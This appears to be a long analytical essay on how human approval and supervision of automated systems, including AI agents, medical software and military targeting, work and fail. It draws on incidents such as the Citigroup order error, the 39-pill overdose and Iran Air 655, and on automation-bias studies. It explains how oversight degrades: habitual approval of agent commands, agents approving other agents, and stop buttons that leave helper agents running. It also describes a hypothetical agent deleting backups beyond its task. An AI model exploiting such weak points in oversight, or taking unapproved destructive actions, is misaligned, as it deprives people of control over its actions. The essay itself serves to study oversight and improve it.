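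| Administration | A nurse checks the patient and gives the dose | Minutes |

The doctor, pharmacist and nurse can each still refuse the drug after the software has finished, so people are in the loop for the drug, and this path has more human approval than the trading one. People are out of the loop for the alert, because nobody approves whether it appears. If a patient's potassium is a fraction above the cut-off, the software shows no alert, and the doctor, pharmacist and nurse might each take that to mean the dose is safe.

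A hospital could also change one step without changing the others. If a pharmacy robot released drugs without a pharmacist's approval, humans would be out of the loop for dispensing, but a doctor would still approve each order and a nurse each dose.

### The FDA's independent review test

The power to refuse is of little use to a doctor who can't tell whether the software's advice is sound. US law takes account of this when it separates medical devices from other clinical software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, decision support software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

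- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from instruments such as heart monitors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software to make a decision about a patient.

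The FDA recommends that, to meet the last criterion, developers state who should use the software, for which patients, and what data it needs. They should also explain in plain language how the algorithm works and how they tested it. The software should show the clinician anything relevant about the particular patient, including which data are missing. In one of the FDA's examples, the software lists treatments for a patient with end-stage kidney disease and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a published guideline and whether any expected information was absent. A doctor with enough time can read the guideline and check the match.

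Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the test because the clinician probably won't have time to review the reasoning. The FDA gives automation bias as a reason, and says urgency worsens this bias because people can't properly consider other information.

The FDA's paired examples show how a program's regulatory status can depend on its use. The agency doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, the agency will oversee it as a device. The FDA makes a similar distinction between software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain and software that does so after an injury, when a patient may need immediate treatment.

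Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, noted that the FDA had moved the time limit from the criterion about recommendations, where it was in 2022, to the one about independent review. This makes more sense, since urgency affects a clinician's ability to check advice more than it affects whether something is advice. But the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". A doctor who sees a 24-hour warning might have half an hour to study it, or thirty seconds between patients.

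Software that fails the test may still go on sale, but the FDA regulates it as a device. A doctor may have the final say with either kind of software, so both can have a human in the loop. The test also covers whether that doctor has the information and time to disagree. However, it assesses the software's intended use and design, so it can't establish that a tired doctor on a night shift will open the guideline. The FDA does say some developers may need to run usability tests.

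### From a deployed agent to a single command

An AI agent can go from an approved task to a harmful command within a minute. Suppose a company deploys an agent to look after its computer systems. Administrators spend a few weeks choosing its model, its tools and the folders it can reach. An engineer then spends a minute typing an instruction to cut data storage costs. The agent takes perhaps twenty seconds to write a plan to find and delete large files that nobody uses. It then starts running commands, many of which finish in less than a second. It may also split the work among ten other agents, each searching and deleting in a different folder at the same time.

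If the engineer approves only the plan, they are in the loop for the plan but out of the loop for each deletion. The plan sounds sensible, but one command deletes last year's backups as if they were unused, and the engineer doesn't see that command before it runs.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by what is left for the user to do. It describes five user roles and follows the same example through each, a request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

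- Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand. It might suggest search terms or complete a line of code, but it doesn't carry out its own suggestions until the user approves them.
- Collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the work. The user might analyse the data and leave the reading to the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
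- Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for advice, for example on which research to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
- Approver: the agent works alone until it needs something from the user, such as a password or permission for a consequential action. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval.
- Observer: the agent makes all the decisions. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise affect the work.

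These roles don't correspond to the three loop labels. An approver is in the loop in the strict sense, at least for the actions on the approval list, but has the second-smallest role of the five. A collaborator who lets the agent read reports without asking is only on the loop for that reading, but has far more influence over the result. A person in the loop can block a certain action but may do nothing else, so being "in the loop" doesn't always mean more involvement than being "on the loop".

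The observer is on the loop because of the off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five roles to help grade the risks of agents, omits the off-switch when it summarises the observer as a user who can only monitor. Without the switch, the user could watch a deletion happen but couldn't stop it, and would no longer be on the loop.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design choice, separate from its ability. Even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every action. They propose that independent bodies certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply only to a specific combination of model, tools and surroundings, so developers who gave the agent a tool for editing databases would have to renew its certificate. That seems right, because the new tool would add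 actions that nobody had considered when setting the level.

Their proposed evaluation fits this idea less well. It first runs the agent without help from a user, and rates it at the observer level if it completes enough of the tasks. This measures whether the agent can manage alone, so an agent that could delete files competently by itself, but whose designers made it ask first, might get the same rating as one that never asks.

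### Approval by another agent

In Feng and colleagues' scheme, a "user" is whoever makes the initial request, and this can be another AI system. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes a request to a specialised medical agent, which makes the chatbot that agent's user.

The same can happen with approvals. In the storage example, the engineer could approve the task and a lead agent could approve each deletion that its ten helpers propose. No human would then approve the individual deletions. An auditor who checked only whether a single helper needed approval would find that it did, and might conclude that a person was in the loop.

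*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives delegation its own level in a scheme called TGP. An agent at level A2 can take a consequential action only after approval. An agent at A3 can act by itself within set bounds, and one at A4 can also pass limited authority to agents below it. This usefully separates permission to act from permission to delegate. But A2 accepts human approval or "equivalent external confirmation", so even the level closest to "in the loop" might not require a person, depending on what counts as equivalent.

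### Software that selects targets for many weapons

Military software can move the important decision away from the weapon. The Maven Smart System, a US platform built by the data company Palantir, combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the steps. AI models search live satellite or drone video and put a yellow box around possible targets. Human analysts review and validate these labels. A user then selects a target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen.

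In this system, people are in the loop for the strike order and are responsible for checking the labels, but nobody approves what the models put in a box or leave out.

With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people work in parallel, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. The Army has tested Maven with a targeting team of about 20. If they split the decisions equally, with one person on each, each person would have about 72 seconds per decision.

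Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, promised that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He also said that AI can shorten processes from hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true, because the final decision is only the last step of a longer process. In September, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses had told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control.

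In *The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Burak Oktenli writes that the mistaken strike on the Iranian girls' school in Minab killed at least 156 people and that the targeting data was about nine years old. The building had once been part of a military compound. A person who approved a strike on a "military facility" would have been in the loop for the strike, but that wouldn't have helped unless someone had also checked whether the data was current.

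Oktenli compares this campaign with the US bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, when bomber crews carried out a plan that had set the targets, the weapons and the number of bombs well beforehand. Oktenli wants commanders to make such judgments where others can inspect them, before the fast part begins, but accepts that a few closely watched sites are easier to strike accurately than a thousand targets, and that armies can't script most combat. The claim that the compressed schedule removed the check on the data is less convincing, because old data has misled slower planners too, as Oktenli acknowledges by mentioning the 1999 strike on an embassy in Belgrade.

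### Whether the software is itself a weapon

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that software which assigns targets and determines when to strike can meet Directive 3000.09's test for an autonomous weapon, even though it has no explosive of its own. They would extend the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is software that commands one.

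Their strongest reason is that reviewing each weapon separately could miss the decision that matters. A drone that flies to a target from a list looks semi-autonomous, but if software wrote the list and sent the drone, no person selected the target. Reviewers who examined only the drone would find nothing unusual, because it would behave the same way whether a person or software had chosen the target.

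However, the new definition would exclude Maven as long as a user must order each strike, because the platform doesn't engage targets without human intervention. Bondar and Mande also write that, under their proposal, the directive would cover any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". This much broader description would include Maven, and perhaps a program that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers. The narrower definition is the better test for an autonomous weapon, but another rule would have to cover target lists. Tan identifies a similar uncertainty about AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders, and suggests that the Pentagon address these agents in its update.

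### What a clear label has to state

The labels work well enough if whoever uses them states the action, the time and what the person can do.

The action matters most in the examples so far, but an approval can also go out of date. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, and it isn't clear whether this covers a search for individual tanks. Saying "the commander approved an attack on this formation 20 minutes ago, and nobody has approved the search" shows this problem, which saying "a human was in the loop" would hide.

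A person's power over the same machine can also differ from one use to another. Anduril, an American weapons company, marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", because the drone can carry out a whole mission while a person supervises. But Tan cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said the operator must still decide whether to engage each target, which would put the operator in the loop. The drone's abilities are the same in both accounts, so the correct label depends only on its settings and the rules for its crew.

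A label for a whole product or operation is therefore usually too vague to check, but an observer can test a label for one action by finding out what happens if the person refuses or doesn't respond. The table applies that test to one system from each field, plus Maven as a second military case. It assumes that the trader and the engineer are watching and have a working stop button, and that the engineer approves only the plan.

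| System | Decision with a wide boundary | Decision in between | Decision with a narrow boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMRAAM missile | Launch at a chosen aircraft: in | Flight with updates from the aircraft: on if the pilot can redirect or abort, otherwise out | Homing with its own radar: out |
| Share-buying algorithm | Parent order: in | Series of child orders: on | One execution: out |
| Potassium alert for digoxin | Giving the dose: in | Ordering the drug: in | Showing or withholding the alert: out |
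| AI agent cutting storage costs | Plan: in | Series of commands: on | One deletion that takes less than a second: out |
| Maven Smart System | Strike order: in | Validating a label: in | Marking an object in the video: out |

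## Approval of each action by a person

The power to refuse an action prevents harm only if the person recognises the harmful action when it comes up and is willing to stop it, and being in the loop guarantees neither. The owner with the faulty thermometer could catch the error only by being in the warm room. If the owner were at the office, they would have only the reading to go by and would sensibly tap "approve".

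The value of an approval therefore depends on what the system shows the person, what else they can check and how long they have. It also depends on how often something is wrong and what the person loses by refusing.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's order. The order system had one field for the value of the sale and another for the quantity, counted in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. *Final Notice* (2024), published by the FCA, Britain's financial markets regulator, describes what happened next almost minute by minute.

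The trader checked the total. But a data feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price of the index and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader didn't look at them.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England's banking regulator, 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader could dismiss the other 646 with one click. Reading all 711 at three seconds each would have taken more than 35 minutes. One warning should have shown the sale's total value, but because of the missing data it showed only a message that the total could not be found. The pop-up offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override.

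The hard blocks removed $248 billion of orders. The trader then confirmed the remaining 291 orders by clicking "OK" in a short final box, which correctly showed their value as about $196 billion. That was more than 3,000 times the amount the trader meant to sell.

An algorithm began to sell the shares in small portions. At 09:07 the trader looked at a separate risk display, saw a large and growing position that made no sense, and went back to find the mistake. Cancelling the order took several attempts. By 09:10 Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had at one point fallen by just over 4%. The bank lost $48 million on the trade, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. Its New York desk had long blocked such orders above a certain total value, which would have stopped this one whatever the trader clicked.

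Poor design explains much of this. Nobody could be expected to read 711 warnings, and the value field was misleading. The trader's response to the last box is harder to blame on the software. By then the trader had checked the total, apparently found it right, and dismissed hundreds of warnings without harm, so the box may have seemed like a formality.

### Thirty-nine pills

In 2013 a nurse at a San Francisco hospital gave a 16-year-old boy 39 antibiotic pills instead of the correct dose of one. Robert Wachter, who headed hospital medicine there, wrote a book centered on the error. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he called the hospital's computer system the best that money could buy.

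A boy had come in for a colonoscopy and needed his usual antibiotic, Septra. A pharmacist asked the doctor to correct the order to 160 mg, according to The Doctor Weighs In's *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*. But for children under 40 kg, the ordering screen defaulted to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, according to the eye surgeons' magazine EyeWorld. The doctor entered 160, meaning milligrams, and the system multiplied it by the boy's weight. For a boy of 38.5 kg, that makes 6,160 mg, or 38½ pills.

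An alert warned the doctor that the order was an overdose. With dozens of tasks waiting and more sick children to see, she assumed it was another meaningless alert and closed it. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to *Alert Fatigue*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Staff who then checked the order saw that the number was correct but didn't notice that the unit was wrong, as Wachter explained in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015).

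The nurse did have doubts. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she had worked at the hospital for ten months and thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead she scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the computer confirmed that the dose was 39 pills. She wondered if the boy was in a research programme. He swallowed all the pills, had a seizure and eventually recovered.

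The doctor and the trader both typed the number they intended, but the system attached the wrong unit to it. Both cases also included a check that could only repeat the mistake. A barcode scan compares the pill with the order, so it can catch a nurse who picks up the wrong drug but not an error in the order itself. Citigroup's value field repeated the trader's own 58 million with a minus sign. People took these checks as confirmation from a second source, although each relied on the original entry.

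The hospital had an advantage over the trading desk because people from three professions handled the order. If a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse each independently catch 90% of errors, only one error in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the pharmacist assumes that the doctor was careful, and the nurse assumes that the pharmacist has checked, they tend to miss the same errors. In the extreme case, one error in ten gets through, the same as with a single approval.

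To refuse, the nurse would also have had to interrupt a busy senior colleague about a dose that the computer, the doctor and the pharmacy had all apparently approved, and she might have looked foolish. Going ahead had no immediate drawback for her.

### Iran Air 655

A person can also misread correct information. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655, an airliner travelling from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. They showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members had reported that it was descending towards them and had sent a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

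The captain, Will Rogers, approved the launch about seven minutes after the airliner took off. His ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and the aircraft had not answered radio warnings. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what was on their screens.

The year before, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the US frigate *Stark*, whose crew never fired at the aircraft that launched them. If flight 655 had been a fighter, Rogers could have lost his ship by refusing to fire, or by waiting another minute.

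Rogers was in the loop in the strictest sense, because he considered the reports before he allowed the launch. But he depended on people who were as afraid and as short of time as he was. A machine would not necessarily have done better. The Aegis data correctly showed the aircraft's altitude and transponder code but did not establish who was flying it, and a program set to fire at anything unidentified that came too close would have killed the same passengers.

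### Why people learn to accept

In ordinary work the pressure is milder, and the main difficulty is that errors are rare. Suppose that one drug order in 1,000 is dangerous. Software flags 90% of the dangerous orders, but it also flags 10% of the safe ones by mistake. Out of 10,000 orders:

- 10 are dangerous, and the software flags 9 of them.
- 9,990 are safe, and the software flags 999 of them.

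Doctors therefore see 1,008 warnings, of which only 9 are real. A doctor who dismissed every warning unread would be right more than 99% of the time.

In general, the share of warnings that are real is

p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the proportion of cases that are dangerous (the base rate), s is the proportion of dangerous cases that the software flags, and f is the proportion of safe cases that it flags by mistake. When p is tiny, f has to be tiny as well. For half of the warnings in this example to be real, the software could flag no more than about one safe order in 1,100.

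Real systems can do badly by this measure. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI and doctors' reasoning, including an independent test of an alert that hundreds of US hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the alert caught only a third of the cases, and about 88% of its alarms were false. The reported figures imply that roughly 7% of patients had sepsis, so the condition was not very rare.

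Each time a doctor dismisses one of these warnings and nothing bad happens, dismissing the next one seems a little more reasonable. Eventually it becomes a habit, and the doctor may no longer be making a real decision. Medical researchers call this alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes a kind of automatism in which clinicians who override alerts by habit miss the ones that could have prevented harm.

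If a doctor spent 30 seconds on each of the 1,008 warnings, the checking would take more than eight hours and catch nine dangerous orders, or about one every 56 minutes. That is surely worth it to prevent a potentially fatal overdose. But the doctor has to find those eight hours in an already full working week, and usually doesn't learn which patients the checking saved.

Approving every action can be worse than responding to warnings, because nothing shows the reviewer which actions to check closely. If an AI agent asks permission for each command, and one command in 1,000 is dangerous, 999 of every 1,000 requests are in effect false alarms. Making the agent more reliable reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining ones harder to catch, since a reviewer who has approved 10,000 good commands has even less reason to expect a bad one.

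### Override rates and what they prove

Doctors at Wachter's hospital may see 30,000 alerts a month and pharmacists 160,000, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary*. Clinicians override most warnings about drugs that may interact. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* counted 7,098 such alerts in one hospital and found that doctors overrode 92% of them. It cites other recent studies that found override rates of 91% to 96%.

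A high override rate doesn't prove that anyone was careless. If 95% of alerts are useless, a careful doctor will override 95% of them. To judge the doctors, one has to know whether the overrides were right. AHRQ's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) summarises a study of nearly 340,000 alerts that clinicians overrode over three years. Nearly all the overrides of warnings about allergies and duplicate drugs were appropriate, while most overrides of warnings about kidney function or age were not. An average over all the alerts would hide these dangerous overrides, which a hospital could address by treating the kidney and age warnings differently.

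The number of alerts per patient also seems to matter. In a primary care study that AHRQ also summarised, clinicians were more likely to override alerts when several concerned the same patient. Neither their overall workload nor seeing the same alert repeatedly made a difference. If that holds elsewhere, fatigue over a long day does not fully explain overrides, and reducing the number of alerts per patient may help more than reducing the number of patients.

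Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, can ask its user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97% in August.

Two reviewers with that same 97% approval rate could differ completely in how much damage they prevent. Suppose each sees 1,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, and approves 970. One refuses all ten dangerous commands, plus 20 harmless ones that looked odd. The other refuses 30 harmless commands and approves all ten dangerous ones.

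Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

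An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was usually recognisable. Time doesn't seem to have been the obstacle either, or at least the company doesn't mention a limit. But the testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code or customers of their own to lose. Engineers would probably look harder if their own database were at stake. Still, indifference alone doesn't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the testers had just as little at stake at the start. One would expect such a fall if harmless requests get people into the habit of accepting.

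Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, so the 39% rate doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans. Still, the rejections show that the same users are willing to refuse when requests are few, written in ordinary language, and made before any work has gone to waste.

### Wrong advice in the reading room

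Before approving something, people often see a recommendation from the machine. Several experiments have tested what happens when the recommendation is wrong.

In Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images that guides what doctors do next. With each image they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

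| Readers | Images rated correctly with right advice | Images rated correctly with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of readers did about equally well when the advice was correct, so an overseer who looked only at ordinary performance would not have learned which readers could resist an error. The very experienced group still got more than half of the images wrong when the advice was incorrect, even though its members averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiologists' society that published the study.

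Every image came with advice, so the experiment doesn't show how the readers would have done alone. Correct advice presumably raised the scores in the middle column, so part of the drop would be the loss of that help. Sánchez also points out that the error rate, 12 in 40, was far above that of systems in clinical use. The drop could be larger at work, where fewer errors would give readers less reason to become suspicious, or smaller, because patients would depend on their answers.

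The lack of an alert can also mislead a reviewer. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, adds that readers spent less time looking at these images. The group was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually large share of AI errors. But the result fits the digoxin example, where a doctor might take the lack of an alert to mean that a dose is safe.

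Experience may protect people from AI errors more in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who assessed brain scans, some of which an AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI's marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

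A person can also judge a case correctly and still follow an AI model's error. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists classified breast images and then recommended what to do next, sometimes while shown a wrong risk estimate from an AI model. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed the recommendation to follow the wrong estimate.

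### Training and time to think

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether bad AI advice misleads doctors who have been trained to evaluate it. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from the model GPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the model's ordinary suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

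Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so the drop in those cases was presumably larger. If the other three were unaffected, it was about 28 points per case.

This result suggests that training and patience may not make approval reliable. The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, far longer than most people spend on an approval, and using the model was optional. About 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial doesn't show that the course was useless, because it had no untrained group, which might have done even worse.

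*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested how people use advice in a military task. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave some of them advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, not soldiers, and other differences between the groups may explain some of the pattern. Still, the results suggest that a short introduction to AI could make operators trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

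People defer to human experts as well as to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors got the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases. Deferring to a source that seems competent is often sensible, but it is hard to know when to stop.

### Whether a person and a machine do better together

Adding human approval to an accurate machine can make the results worse if people overrule good advice and accept bad advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involve making a decision, such as approving an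 action. Combining the two tended to help where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better.

This may be because a person can improve a machine's output only by knowing which parts to reject. Someone who is better at the task than the machine can usually tell, but someone who is worse often can't and replaces right answers with wrong ones. Medical Economics reported that a later review of 52 clinical studies also found that doctors working with AI didn't outperform the AI alone.

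But average performance isn't enough to judge whether a person helps when some errors are catastrophic. If a machine makes ten small mistakes and one disastrous one in 10,000 decisions, adding a person might raise the small mistakes to 30 but prevent the disaster. Most people would still want the person there, even though the average error rate, which these experiments mostly measure, would be worse. The experiments with wrong advice suggest that the person shouldn't be relied on to prevent the disaster, but they don't show that this never happens.

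### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of a person refusing to believe a machine's warning. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. His job was to evaluate the warning and report it to his superiors. He correctly told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the flare of rocket engines.

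Petrov later explained that he doubted the warning because an American attack would hardly begin with five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar had detected nothing. This was in effect the base-rate argument. A real attack was very unlikely, and one with five missiles even less likely, so a malfunction was the better explanation even though the computer rated the warning as highly reliable.

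Rogers and Petrov both had only minutes to decide, and wrongly holding back would have had terrible consequences in either case. But the radar and his knowledge of how wars were expected to start gave Petrov evidence from outside the system that raised the alarm. The best argument for human approval is probably that a person can use facts the designers never gave the machine, such as a nurse's knowledge that nobody takes 39 antibiotic pills.

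The case is easy to overstate. Petrov was in the loop for reporting the warning but could not launch missiles, and officers above him might have doubted the warning themselves. People also remember him because he was right, and one success doesn't tell us how often people in his position would succeed. Petrov himself suggested in interviews that another officer on the same shift might have passed the warning on.

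### Directing attention to the risky cases

Evidence from Sweden is better because it comes from routine breast screening of more than 100,000 women. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas on the images. Radiologists still read every mammogram. One read most of the examinations, and two read those with the highest scores, where a second reading was most likely to find something.

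With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Sánchez also gives the results of the completed trial, which followed the women until their next screening to find cancers that surfaced in between. Radiologists had missed some of these interval cancers at the first screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the researchers could conclude that the new method was no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and the readers correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

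Wrong advice did great damage in the experiments, but AI helped a lot in this trial, probably mainly because its advice was wrong less often. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately included many errors to see how readers would respond. In routine screening the AI is usually right, and the help it gives in those cases outweighs the harm from its occasional errors. The Swedish readers may well have missed some cancers because the AI gave them a low score, but the interval cancers suggest that any such losses were smaller than the gains, or at least no larger. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers found would never have caused trouble.

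The format of the advice probably helped too. A mark on an image shows the radiologist where to look, and inspecting that spot takes seconds. Checking a diagnosis proposed by a language model takes about as much work as making one. Sánchez suggests this may be why access to GPT-4 barely changed doctors' scores on difficult cases in a trial with 50 doctors (76% with it and 74% without), although the model alone scored 92%. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

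Sorting cases by risk also changes how often reviewers encounter what they are looking for. If one mammogram in 200 shows cancer, a radiologist can go through a whole session without seeing a cancer. If an AI puts the riskiest tenth in a separate list, and that tenth contains most of the cancers, perhaps one mammogram in 25 on the list shows cancer, and the radiologist has more reason to stay alert. However, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a higher proportion of cancers in a list may shift a radiologist's threshold for calling an image abnormal without the radiologist noticing.

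### Asking less often

The same idea can apply to other approvals. Suppose an AI agent asks an engineer to approve 500 commands in a day, and the engineer spends five seconds on each, or about 42 minutes in total. If the engineer approved only the ten commands that would delete data or change a live system, the same 42 minutes would allow more than four minutes for each, enough to open a folder the agent wants to delete and see what is in it.

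The content of the request would still matter. Citigroup's last box gave the total value but didn't compare it with the desk's usual trades. A warning such as "You are about to sell 3,000 times your normal amount" would have been harder to click past, at least the first time. Dratsch suggested showing how confident the AI is and making users feel accountable for their own decisions. Explaining the AI's reasoning is a more doubtful remedy, since Sánchez found that persuasive explanations may increase trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. It would probably help more to give the approver information that the machine didn't produce, such as the patient's weight and last dose, or the engineer's own list of backups.

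Refusing could also be made easier. A nurse who can send an unusual dose back to the pharmacy with one tap doesn't have to interrupt anyone or accuse a doctor of a mistake.

Asking less often also carries a risk, because something has to choose which ten of the 500 commands the engineer reviews. If the software making that choice mistakes last year's backups for temporary files, their deletion will be among the 490 commands that the engineer never sees.

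## Supervision by a person who can override

The engineer who approves ten of an agent's 500 commands can still watch the other 490 run, which puts them on the loop for those commands. To save last year's backups, they would have to notice the deletion, understand that the folder isn't temporary, decide to step in, and press a stop button that works. An override prevents the harm only if

t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_stop < t_harm

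Timing starts when the error begins. The fourth term is the time from pressing the button until the system actually halts, and t_harm is the time until the damage is done.

Suppose the agent deletes 1,000 backup files one by one over five minutes. The engineer notices after 60 seconds, spends 30 seconds working out what is happening and five deciding to stop it, and the agent halts a second later. By then it has deleted about 320 files. If the agent instead deletes the whole folder with one command that takes half a second, even an alert engineer can't react in time to save any of them.

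The button can also fail if it halts a lead agent but not the ten helpers working for it. The deletions then continue after the engineer thinks they have ended.

### Long watches in which nothing happens

Supervisors can find it hard to notice when something goes wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about people who monitor automated industrial plants, cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need alarms, but somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Managers sometimes make operators log readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

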